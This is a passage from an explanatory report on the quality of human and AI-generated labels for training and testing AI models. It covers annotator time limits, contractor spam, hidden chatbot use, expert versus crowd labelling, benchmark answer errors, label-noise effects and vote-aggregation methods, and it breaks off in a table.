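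| Viewing time | Accuracy of individual labels | Images kept, out of 250 | Accuracy of the kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 161 | 99.6% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 212 | 99.95% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 203 | 100% |

Individual accuracy rose by almost ten percentage points between a tenth of a second and a full second, then fell slightly at 2.5 seconds. The fall may be chance, since each group had only ten people. It may also be boredom, since nobody could answer before the time was up and some people in the 2.5-second group complained that it was too slow.

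Voting made even the fastest group's labels look excellent, but only by discarding more than a third of the images. Lim and colleagues describe the rule as a two-thirds majority, but it seems to have required all three annotators to agree, because nearly all of the images would have survived if two matching votes had been enough. The discarded images were probably the harder ones. Individual accuracy in the fastest group was only 68.8% on photographs in which the dog was small. A project that drops contested images would end up with very clean labels but few photographs of this kind. The researchers suggest showing contested images again for longer, or to more people.

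No group labelled the dogs without a time limit, so the experiment can't show exactly how much a limit lowers accuracy. The researchers instead compared their results with an older dataset in which people had unlimited time to recognise simpler things, such as frogs and trucks. The one-second group did about as well as the people who labelled that dataset. In the older data, most people spent longer on the images they got wrong than on those they got right, which suggests that extra time often doesn't help people label a hard image correctly.

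A short time limit may therefore do little damage when a trained person can recognise something at a glance. Grading an essay in five minutes is different because the annotator has to read it first. The participants in this study had also practised, passed a test and earned at least $15 an hour.

### Scale AI's work for Google

Several of these problems seem to have combined in Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was supposed to employ specialists to help train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes a June 2025 Inc. magazine report on internal documents about the programme, covering March 2023 to April 2024. According to the documents, contractors flooded the programme with "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

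The contractors worked through Remotasks and Outlier. Clients required certain degrees for some projects, but a former manager who reviewed work at Remotasks told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said that the team that assigned people once sent over 800 spammers, who spammed every task. Former contractors said that many spammers were paid because there were too few staff to catch them. Some of those who lost their accounts came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

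Scale AI took crude measures to stop this. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. It also told staff in memos to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Banning a country excludes honest annotators along with spammers and changes whose judgements the dataset contains.

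Landymore links the spam to Scale AI's low pay. But one former contributor told Inc. that "people made so much money", which suggests that the lack of checks mattered more. Raising pay without checking the work would make spam more profitable.

Scale AI said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivering anything to customers. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found Scale AI files that marked workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating".

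The documents Inc. described show that bad work entered the programme, but not how much of it reached Google, whether Google filtered the data again or whether any model became worse. Landymore wonders whether the spam could explain mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence.

Checking degrees at recruitment does not guarantee that qualified people do the labelling. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* describes an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while people on minimal wages did the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier, so the person who labels the data may not be the person who was vetted.

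### Annotators who use chatbots

Annotators who are paid a fixed price per task can earn more per hour by using a chatbot to finish writing tasks in seconds. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West looked for this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by paying 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and summaries that ChatGPT had produced. It classified 46% of the 46 new summaries as synthetic, or 33% counting only those it gave a very high probability of being synthetic. The researchers estimated that the task paid about $15 an hour, so very low pay can't be the whole explanation.

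The next month, some of the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They estimated that about 30% of workers used a chatbot when nobody mentioned chatbots. In a second round, they randomly assigned 720 people to different instructions and obstacles. Chatbot use was 27.6% without any restriction, 24% when the researchers either asked people directly not to use a chatbot or disabled copying and pasting, and about 16% when they did both.

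Workers did not reliably admit to using a chatbot when asked afterwards. Of the 31 people identified as chatbot users by signs such as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

These percentages come from the summer of 2023 and from a task that was tedious for people but easy for a chatbot. The researchers already noted that new tools could read images or work on selected text without copying it, which would get around their obstacles. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so the figures are a historical baseline and not an estimate for 2026.

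The synthetic summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried an abstract's essential information, compared with 31% for the human ones. Among summaries the classifier judged to be human, those by people directly told not to use a chatbot kept fewer keywords, perhaps because some careful writers also followed the instruction most strictly. But the synthetic summaries were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6% compared with 27.1% for the human ones. A reviewer who reads the summaries one at a time would see that they are good but miss how much they repeat each other.

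The studies measured writing, but the same problem could affect labels. Suppose five annotators each label a factual question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead copy the answer of a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, each annotator becomes more accurate, but the vote is right only 85% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. They would also agree perfectly, so the usual quality check, agreement between annotators, would give the worse labels a higher score.

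When the task is labelling offensiveness, copied chatbot answers would hide differences of opinion as well as errors. If all five annotators of the Fox News tweet had pasted in the same chatbot's answer, the dataset would contain a unanimous vote and no record that two of them found the tweet offensive.

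## When expert annotators do better than non-experts

Well-paid, careful annotators who do the work themselves can still get labels wrong because they lack the necessary knowledge. Hiring experts is the obvious remedy, but they are expensive and scarce, so dataset builders need to know which tasks require them.

Annotators can be experts in different ways. A radiologist who labels scans knows medicine. Someone who has spent a week practising a project's labelling rules may know no medicine, but can apply the rules as their creators intended. Someone who has often received abuse online may recognise a threat that other readers miss.

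Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Whose Ground Truth?* that such lived experience can be a form of expertise, as professional experience is. They cite a survey in which women who had experienced online abuse were more likely than men to identify it as abuse. They also describe a project that labelled Twitter images to detect how gang-involved young people in Chicago were drawn into violence, which required annotators to understand local language and gang activity. But they caution that people in the same demographic group do not always share the same lived experience.

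Better rules can help annotators even when their knowledge of the subject stays the same. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had people label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. An early pilot asked for one overall judgement, and agreement was only 0.175 (Fleiss' kappa). The researchers then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. In the later rounds, agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha). The gap is large, although the two coefficients are not strictly comparable.

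### How many non-experts match one expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, asked how many Mechanical Turk workers it takes to match one expert. Six experts had already rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Ten workers then rated each headline again. The researchers averaged the ratings of two workers, then three, and so on, until the average followed the other experts' ratings at least as closely as a single expert's did.

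| What annotators rated | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|
| Anger | 2 |
| Disgust | 2 |
| Sadness | 2 |
| Positive or negative tone | 5 |
| Joy | 7 |
| Surprise | 9 |
| Fear | More than 10 |

Across all seven ratings combined, four workers matched one expert. On fear, ten workers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.71 for the expert.

Snow and colleagues also tried four other tasks, for which they compared workers' combined answers with existing reference answers:

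- When judging whether one sentence followed from another, the majority vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.
- When rating how similar two words were, the average of ten workers had a correlation of 0.952 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.958 in an earlier study.
- When deciding which of two events came first, ten workers' votes were right 94% of the time. Nobody had measured experts' agreement on this version of the task.
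- When choosing the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, workers' votes differed from the reference answer only once. The answer key said that the Egyptian president was the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers correctly rejected this.

All 21,690 labels together cost $25.82.

The researchers got more accurate labels from the same workers by giving more weight to the votes of reliable ones. They measured each worker's accuracy on items that experts had labelled. In the simplest version, a worker who is right with probability a gets a vote worth log(a / (1 − a)). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses between two options gets zero. A fuller version, which also allowed for workers who favoured one answer, raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the ordering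 task.

Snow and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict the emotions in headlines. On five of the seven ratings, models trained on one worker's label per headline did better, on average, than models trained on one expert's labels. The researchers suggest that this is because each set of worker labels came from several people, which diluted any one person's tendencies, whereas each set of expert labels reflected the tendencies of one person. But all of the models were weak. The average correlation between their predictions and the remaining experts' ratings was only 0.12 for models trained on one expert's labels and 0.19 for models trained on ten workers' labels.

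### Knowledge that a vote cannot supply

Any fluent reader can judge whether a headline is sad, and different readers will make different mistakes. Voting works because the mistakes differ, so it fails if all the workers lack the same piece of knowledge.

*CRACKS* (Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues, 2024) asked people to mark geological faults in seismic images of the rock under the North Sea. A fault appears as a break in the layers, which anyone can learn to see. But to decide where a fault ends, or whether a line is one long fault or several short ones, an annotator has to understand how the layers moved. One geophysicist labelled 400 images, as did eight graduate students who had worked with seismic data and 26 Mechanical Turk workers who had watched a five-minute video.

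The researchers trained models to detect faults and tested them against the geophysicist's labels. They used only 815 of the geophysicist's 7,636 faults for training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a detection counts as correct if it sufficiently overlaps a fault the geophysicist marked.

| Labels used for training | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices (average) | 0.219 |
| Graduate students (average) | 0.278 |
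| Novices and students combined | 0.354 |
| Geophysicist | 0.425 |
| Novices and students combined, then geophysicist | 0.457 |
| Novices, then geophysicist (average) | 0.460 |
| Graduate students, then geophysicist (average) | 0.466 |

Combining the non-experts' labels helped a good deal, but more than 220,000 of them still produced a worse model than 815 labels from the geophysicist. The best results came from training on non-expert labels first and then on the geophysicist's. For a project with only a little expert time, this seems better than relying on one kind of annotator.

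The novices marked 48% of the faults they identified as certain, compared with 24% for the students, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. The published counts imply that the geophysicist was certain about only 11%.

The study probably overstates the value of expertise somewhat, because the same geophysicist supplied both the expert training labels and the test labels. A model trained on that person's labels could learn their habits, such as how far to extend a faint line, and score higher as a result. The researchers could have used a second geophysicist to separate the effect of geological knowledge from the effect of personal habits.

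### Activists and amateurs

For hate speech, the relevant expertise is harder to define. In 2016, Waseem compared labels from amateurs with labels from feminist and anti-racist activists. According to Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the amateurs labelled more text as hateful than the activists did, even though both groups had received training. Denton and colleagues report that including the activists' judgements led to better-aligned models.

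Perhaps the activists were better at telling an attack from a harmless use of the same words. Chance and colleagues describe how some Black, LGBTQIA+ and female speakers have reclaimed slurs as signs of solidarity or pride. An amateur who doesn't know this might add label noise by flagging every post that contains one of these slurs.

But the activists may have defined hate speech more narrowly than most people do. In that case neither group was mistaken, and the better choice depends on whose definition the model is meant to follow. The models' results can't settle this on their own, because a model trained on activists' labels has an advantage whenever it is also tested against activists' labels.

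A more recent comparison found no such difference in how much the two groups flagged. In *MAMITA*, Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2025) had experts and volunteers label 1,880 Italian memes as misogynous or not. Three of the five experts and four to ten of the 231 volunteers judged each meme. By majority vote, the experts marked 57.7% of the memes as misogynous and the volunteers marked 58.8%, with ties counted as misogynous.

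The experts were unanimous on 81% of the memes, compared with 43% for the volunteers. Three people are more likely to be unanimous than ten, but the experts' agreement coefficient was also much higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.43 for the volunteers. The experts worked from definitions written for an earlier dataset, so some of their agreement may come from applying the same rules rather than from a deeper understanding of misogyny.

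Denton and colleagues point out that a developer may want annotators to set aside their lived experience if the labels are supposed to record what a platform's policy forbids. The relevant expert is then someone who knows the policy well, even if a person who has suffered abuse would label some content differently.

### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Experts also write the questions and answers that developers use to test AI models. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed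 to answer.

That rule tends to let mistakes through. If an author supplies a wrong answer, a model that solves the problem correctly will appear to have failed, and the question will pass. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answers and all of those passed, they would make up 27% of the questions that went on to human review.

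The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organisers did not expect them to check every solution fully. According to the guidelines in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a review should take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes. Raters complain about similar time targets, but this limit was a deliberate choice about what to check.

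Estimates of how many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong vary with the method. The organisers recruited students from top American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, then discussed apparent errors with the students and the question writers until they agreed. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the final answers. A separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health put disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had earlier published a review titled "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong".

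Some of the dissenters may have misunderstood the task. The organisers say that certain multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed answers, whereas some outside reviewers looked for published evidence that an answer was true. Those reviewers knew the subject but not the labelling scheme. In other cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Experts in the same broad field can therefore have different gaps in their knowledge, which is a good reason to use several.

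In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with the help of outside experts and AI models. They approved 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many faults were in the wording, such as leaving out an assumption needed to solve the question, and the researchers classed questions as uncertain when they lacked the expertise or evidence to decide. The three-quarters of questions that were repaired or left uncertain therefore did not necessarily have wrong answers.

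Correcting the errors raised the scores of eight leading models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Part of this gain may have arisen because the experts who made the corrections could see answers proposed by AI models, which could have influenced them. Even so, a developer who used the original test would have underestimated what the models could do.

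Experts judging the quality of research often have no answer to look up. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that people choosing the better of two AI safety proposals would match experts' labels about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts also struggle when nobody yet knows the answer. In *SciPredict*, a test of predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, specialists were right only about 20% of the time, while leading AI models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%.

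### Do experts think alike?

Hiring experts could also introduce a systematic difference if shared education and professional habits led them all to judge the same way. There is some evidence of this in the headlines that Snow and colleagues studied, where individual experts' ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.43 for individual workers. But when the researchers compared each expert with an average that also included the workers' ratings, the experts' correlation rose slightly, to 0.61, so the workers seem to have supplied useful information that a handful of experts did not.

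The one expert in the TikTok study relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd workers' labels and agreed with the majority on 88% of them. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.65 compared with 0.47.

People in the same profession can also disagree sharply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they can't. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the basic AI safety idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. If a project hired "AI experts" to judge risks, its labels would depend heavily on which experts it hired, and many of the experts would lack some of the relevant knowledge.

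Annotators who share a profession and an identity can still disagree. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers and asked them about slurs that their own communities had reclaimed. The annotators agreed little, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur.

The evidence doesn't support treating experts as a uniform group. Having too few of them is a more reliable cause of labeling problems. Experts are expensive, so a project may hire only one or three, and their personal tendencies are then unlikely to cancel out. Three doctors from one hospital could also share local habits that thirty doctors from different hospitals would not.

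### AI models as annotators

AI models can now label text much more cheaply than people. Hakimi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT matched trained annotators' labels better than crowd workers did on several tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Using a model also spares people from reading abusive or disturbing posts.

Hakimi and colleagues tested whether labels from language models could replace human ones for training a hate speech classifier. Six people on Prolific labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for a total of $416, or about 8 cents each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The researchers also used Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download and run. They trained classifiers on the different sets of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled.

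Classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels did better than those trained on human labels, at roughly a tenth of the total cost. The result held when the researchers scored the classifiers against soft labels instead of the majority vote. Classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels did at least as well as those trained on human labels.

The study shows that a developer with a fixed budget may get a better classifier from a large number of AI labels than from a small number of human ones. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 judged individual comments more accurately than people did, because the classifiers trained on its labels had more than six times as many examples as those trained on human labels. Each human training label was also a single person's judgement, so other annotators couldn't outvote a mistake.

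The advantage appeared only when the models answered the same two questions as the human annotators. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of the comments as hostile to immigrants with those questions, but 30.2% when it had to make one overall judgement. The choice of model also mattered, since Qwen3.5 marked 30.6% even with the two questions. It too often flagged comments about border control and about immigrants competing for jobs and resources.

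A classifier trained on Qwen3.5's labels could learn to flag legitimate criticism of immigration policy, because a model's tendencies affect all of its labels. Hakimi and colleagues found this problem only because they had human labels for comparison, and they conclude that people remain essential for evaluation.

AI models can lean strongly towards one answer on expert tasks too. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, measured against experts' judgements. With a standard prompt, Meta's older Llama 3.3 approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt made the model stricter more than it improved its judgement. The model then caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

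Models are also useful for finding experts' mistakes. Before using several statistics exams to test AI models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked by hand the multiple-choice questions whose official answer no more than one model had given. It found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 such questions, and none in the keys to two other exams. This method focuses experts' limited time on the most suspicious items, but it misses any mistake that the models share with the answer key.

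## How labelling errors affect a trained model

A few scattered labelling errors usually do a model little harm, because training picks up patterns that hold across many examples. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm, because the model learns that pattern too.

### Lost data and shifted boundaries

Random errors, such as slips of the finger, are equally likely on every item. Class-dependent errors are more likely for some true answers than for others. For example, the raters who had five minutes to check a three-hour video would miss many violations but rarely flag one that wasn't there. Item-dependent errors come from an item's content, such as sarcasm that most readers overlook, and annotator-dependent errors come from the annotator's habits.

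A formula in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes what random and class-dependent errors do to yes-or-no labels:

observed = a + (b − a) × true

For a given kind of post, "true" is the share that is really offensive, and "observed" is the share that annotators label offensive. They label a harmless post offensive with probability a and an offensive one with probability b.

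Suppose annotators make random errors 20% of the time, so that a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. If 70% of a certain kind of post is offensive, they will label 62% of it offensive. If exactly half is offensive, they will label half offensive. A classifier that flags whatever annotators would probably call offensive therefore flags the same kinds of post as it would with perfect labels, and its decision boundary, the line between what it flags and what it passes, doesn't move.

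If annotators never flag a harmless post but miss 40% of the offensive ones, a is 0 and b is 0.6. They label only 42% of the first kind of post offensive, so the classifier passes all posts of that kind. It now flags a kind of post only if more than 83% of those posts are offensive. Collecting more labels from these annotators would make the boundary more precise but would not correct this error.

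Random errors mainly increase the amount of data a classifier needs. In the first example, they shrink the gap between 70% and an even split from 20 percentage points to 12. The number of examples needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the classifier needs about (20/12)², or 2.8, times as many. As a rough rule, n yes-or-no labels with a random error rate of e are as useful as n × (1 − 2e)² correct ones. That is 64% as many at a 10% error rate, 36% at 20% and 4% at 40%.

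Item-dependent errors shift the classifier's decision boundary only in some places. If most annotators overlook sarcasm, the classifier will learn to accept sarcastic insults, even if it handles everything else well. No single correction for a and b can fix this, because these error rates differ from one kind of post to another.

The effect of one annotator's habits depends on who labels what. If a project hands out posts at random, a strict annotator makes the whole dataset slightly stricter. If that annotator labels all the posts about football, the model may learn that talk about football is offensive. (Whole groups of annotators can share a habit too.)

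Real errors cluster on certain items. In the study where four people labelled pairs of sentences, Chew and colleagues found that the odds of a label differing from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify the ambiguous pairs.

### What happens to language models

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the damage from labelling errors by adding them on purpose. They took Laya, a small language model that reads a message and picks from a list of answers, such as which department should handle a complaint, and trained it further on 2,818 examples. They tested it on 1,065 others. In some runs they replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong answers. In another they used the wrong answer that Laya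 was already most likely to choose, so that a question about logging in, for instance, was labelled as a question about passwords.

| Errors added to the training labels | Laya's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% |
| 20%, tempting | 79.4% |

The tempting errors did about as much damage as twice as many random ones. Khan and Misri estimate that the full dataset with 20% random errors was as useful as about 1,100 clean examples, or 39% of its size. With 20% tempting errors, it was as useful as about 460, or 16%. The rough rule above predicts 36% for the random errors, but the close match is partly luck, because the rule is for two options and Laya chose among as many as twelve. With 40% errors, the rule's prediction is far too low.

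Labelling errors also made Laya underconfident. After training on clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy, but after training on labels with 20% random errors, it was 12.3 points below. With such a model, a company that passes low-confidence cases to staff would have them check many answers that were already right.

Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once. AI models wrote all the original labels, so the results may not carry over to human mistakes. A second AI model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. When it disagreed on multiple-choice questions, it picked the tempting answer about half the time, which suggests that naturally occurring errors are a mixture of the two kinds.

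Larger losses appear in Li and Sen (2026), *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. They trained three older language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones after reversing some of the labels at random:

| Reversed labels | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

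All three models still performed fairly well with 20% wrong labels, but at 40% Qwen2 was barely better than random guessing. Llama-2 did better with 30% wrong labels than with none, probably by chance, which suggests that small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

In theory, random reversals don't move the boundary, so these losses show how much harm losing data can do by itself. A large model can also memorise individual wrong labels. Li and Sen cite research showing that neural networks learn the general pattern first and memorise the mistakes later, so stopping training early can help.

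Mistakes in the labels mattered far more than mistakes in the text. When Li and Sen put typing errors into up to 40% of the reviews and left the labels alone, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Wrong answers also did little harm to the two larger models in English-to-French translation. These answers were unrelated sentences, which probably gave the models no consistent wrong pattern to learn.

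Both studies probably understate the damage from real annotators' errors, because artificial errors tend to harm models less. Li and Sen cite earlier work in which BERT was robust to artificial errors but performed much worse with realistic ones that depended on the item being labelled.

### Errors in the test

Wrong labels in a test set distort measurements of a model's performance without changing the model itself. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used image, text and audio test sets for such errors. They used trained models to find labels that looked wrong, then showed each item to five Mechanical Turk workers, who confirmed about half of the suspected errors.

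The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. It was about 6% for ImageNet, the best-known set of labelled photographs. Experts also reviewed a sample of ImageNet photographs that the software had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. But in more than half of those cases, the given label was right and another label also fitted.

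When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in the full ImageNet test, the ranking of 34 models hardly changed, although people often cite their study as evidence that label errors change which model ranks first. The ranking changed greatly only on the mislabelled photographs. There, NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original wrong labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the full test if mislabelled photographs made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

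The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes. That is plausible, but the comparison favours ResNet-50, and probably ResNet-18 too, on the photographs with corrected labels. The researchers had used ResNet-50 to find the suspected errors, and they corrected a label only if workers agreed with the alternative it suggested. The models are also old now, so their rankings are mainly of historical interest, and the error rates are the more lasting finding.

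### How far voting helps

The usual remedy for label noise is to ask several people and take a vote. If n annotators (an odd number) are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k annotators are right. With three annotators who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. Nine such annotators match one expert who is right 90% of the time.

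The calculation changes completely if annotators share some of their errors. Suppose one post in five misleads everybody, perhaps because it depends on slang that none of them know. On the other posts, each annotator is right 87.5% of the time and errs independently. Each annotator's overall accuracy is still 70%, but the vote can never do better than 80%:

| Annotators | Vote accuracy, independent errors | Vote accuracy, some shared errors |
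|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.5% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80.0% |

When annotators make the same errors, a tenth annotator adds almost nothing, and the expert remains more accurate however many people vote. Voting can even reduce accuracy. On items that each annotator gets right only 40% of the time, a vote among nine annotators would be right only 27% of the time.

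Annotators can make the same errors for reasons unrelated to their knowledge. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which the share of labels marking a tweet as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across five versions of a labelling form. If a form's layout biases everyone's labels in the same direction, adding more annotators who use that form won't remove the bias.

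*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats repeated labels from one expert as equivalent to labels from several annotators, which is reasonable only when the expert's errors come from lapses of attention.

Majority voting also wastes information when annotators differ in ability. If three people are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so using only the best annotator's labels would be slightly better, though it is difficult to find out who that is.

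### Estimating who is reliable

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, describe the standard solution, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Snow and colleagues had weighted workers' votes by checking them against experts' labels. The Dawid–Skene method needs no expert, because it estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together:

1. Estimate each item's true label, starting with a majority vote.
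2. Compare each annotator's labels with those estimates to work out the annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose annotators A, B and C each label the same 20 posts. They all agree on nine. A and C outvote B on five, A and B outvote C on another five, and B and C outvote A on one, which A alone calls offensive. If the majority label counts as correct, A is right on 95% of the posts, and B and C are each right on 75%.

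Someone who is right 95% of the time is right 19 times for every mistake, so on the post that only A labelled offensive, A's vote counts 19 to 1 in favour of "offensive". B's and C's votes each count 3 to 1 against, or 9 to 1 together. If offensive and harmless posts are equally common, the odds are 19 to 9 that the post is offensive, a probability of 68%, so the method overturns the majority. When it recalculates the error rates, A's estimated accuracy rises to 95.6%, B's and C's fall to 71.3%, and the probability that A was right about the post rises to 78%.

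The example gives each annotator a single accuracy, but the full method estimates a confusion matrix for each one, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true answer. The method can therefore account for error rates that differ between classes. If an annotator often misses offensive posts but never flags harmless ones, an "offensive" label from them is much stronger evidence than a "harmless" one.

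*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with a majority vote in a simulation. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and the vote recovered 85.4%. When errors depended on the class, Dawid–Skene's lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the number of labels per item.

Gains on real labels can be smaller. Khetan and colleagues used the original workers' labels from MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which about nine people had marked the objects in each image. A model trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 0.433, while one trained on the dataset's final, checked labels scored 0.512. Training on Dawid–Skene labels gave a score of 0.447, which closed less than a fifth of that gap.

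### When the method trusts the wrong people

The Dawid–Skene method has no outside source of truth, so it estimates annotators' accuracy only from how well they agree with one another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". If every item has only one label, there are no disagreements, and the method rates every annotator as perfect. It also can't distinguish a set of good annotators from a set who always give the opposite answer, because both produce the same pattern of agreement, so its users have to assume that at least one annotator does better than chance.

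The method also assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which share much of their training data and so make the same mistakes. A method that counts their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence picks the wrong label, even if it is given each annotator's exact error rates.

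Weighting votes by each annotator's estimated accuracy can most disadvantage careful annotators who are in the minority. Suppose four of the five people who label each post come from one group, the fifth comes from another, and the two groups read 30% of posts differently. Even if everyone labels carefully, the fifth person is outvoted on all of those posts. The method's first estimate of their accuracy is 70%, the same as for someone who mislabels 30% of posts through carelessness. It then gives their votes less weight, which makes the majority's answer look more certain. The same would happen to a doctor labelling alongside four amateurs who all believed the same medical myth.

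In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, split 80% to 20% between two groups, with five labels for each of 500 items. As they increased the share of items on which the groups differed, Dawid–Skene and four other standard methods for combining labels kept recovering the majority's answers but recovered fewer and fewer of the minority's. They warn that a project team could wrongly conclude that it had hired bad annotators.

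Their own method estimates a separate true label for each group. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method. But it requires data on which group each annotator belongs to, and it assumes that careful members of a group always agree. The simulation used the same assumption, which favoured their method. An earlier extension, from *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021), also uses annotators' groups to estimate their error rates, but it estimates only one true label per item.

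### Another label or another item?

If a question has a correct answer, a project can spend its next label on checking an old item or on adding a new one. Eckman and colleagues report that large projects typically collect about three labels per item. The rough rule for random errors gives a sense of when that makes sense. Suppose a project can afford 9,000 labels from annotators who are right 70% of the time. The table shows how many perfectly labelled posts its data would be worth if the posts themselves were free, and if obtaining each post cost as much as three labels:

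| Labels per post | Value if posts are free | Value if a post costs three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | 360 |
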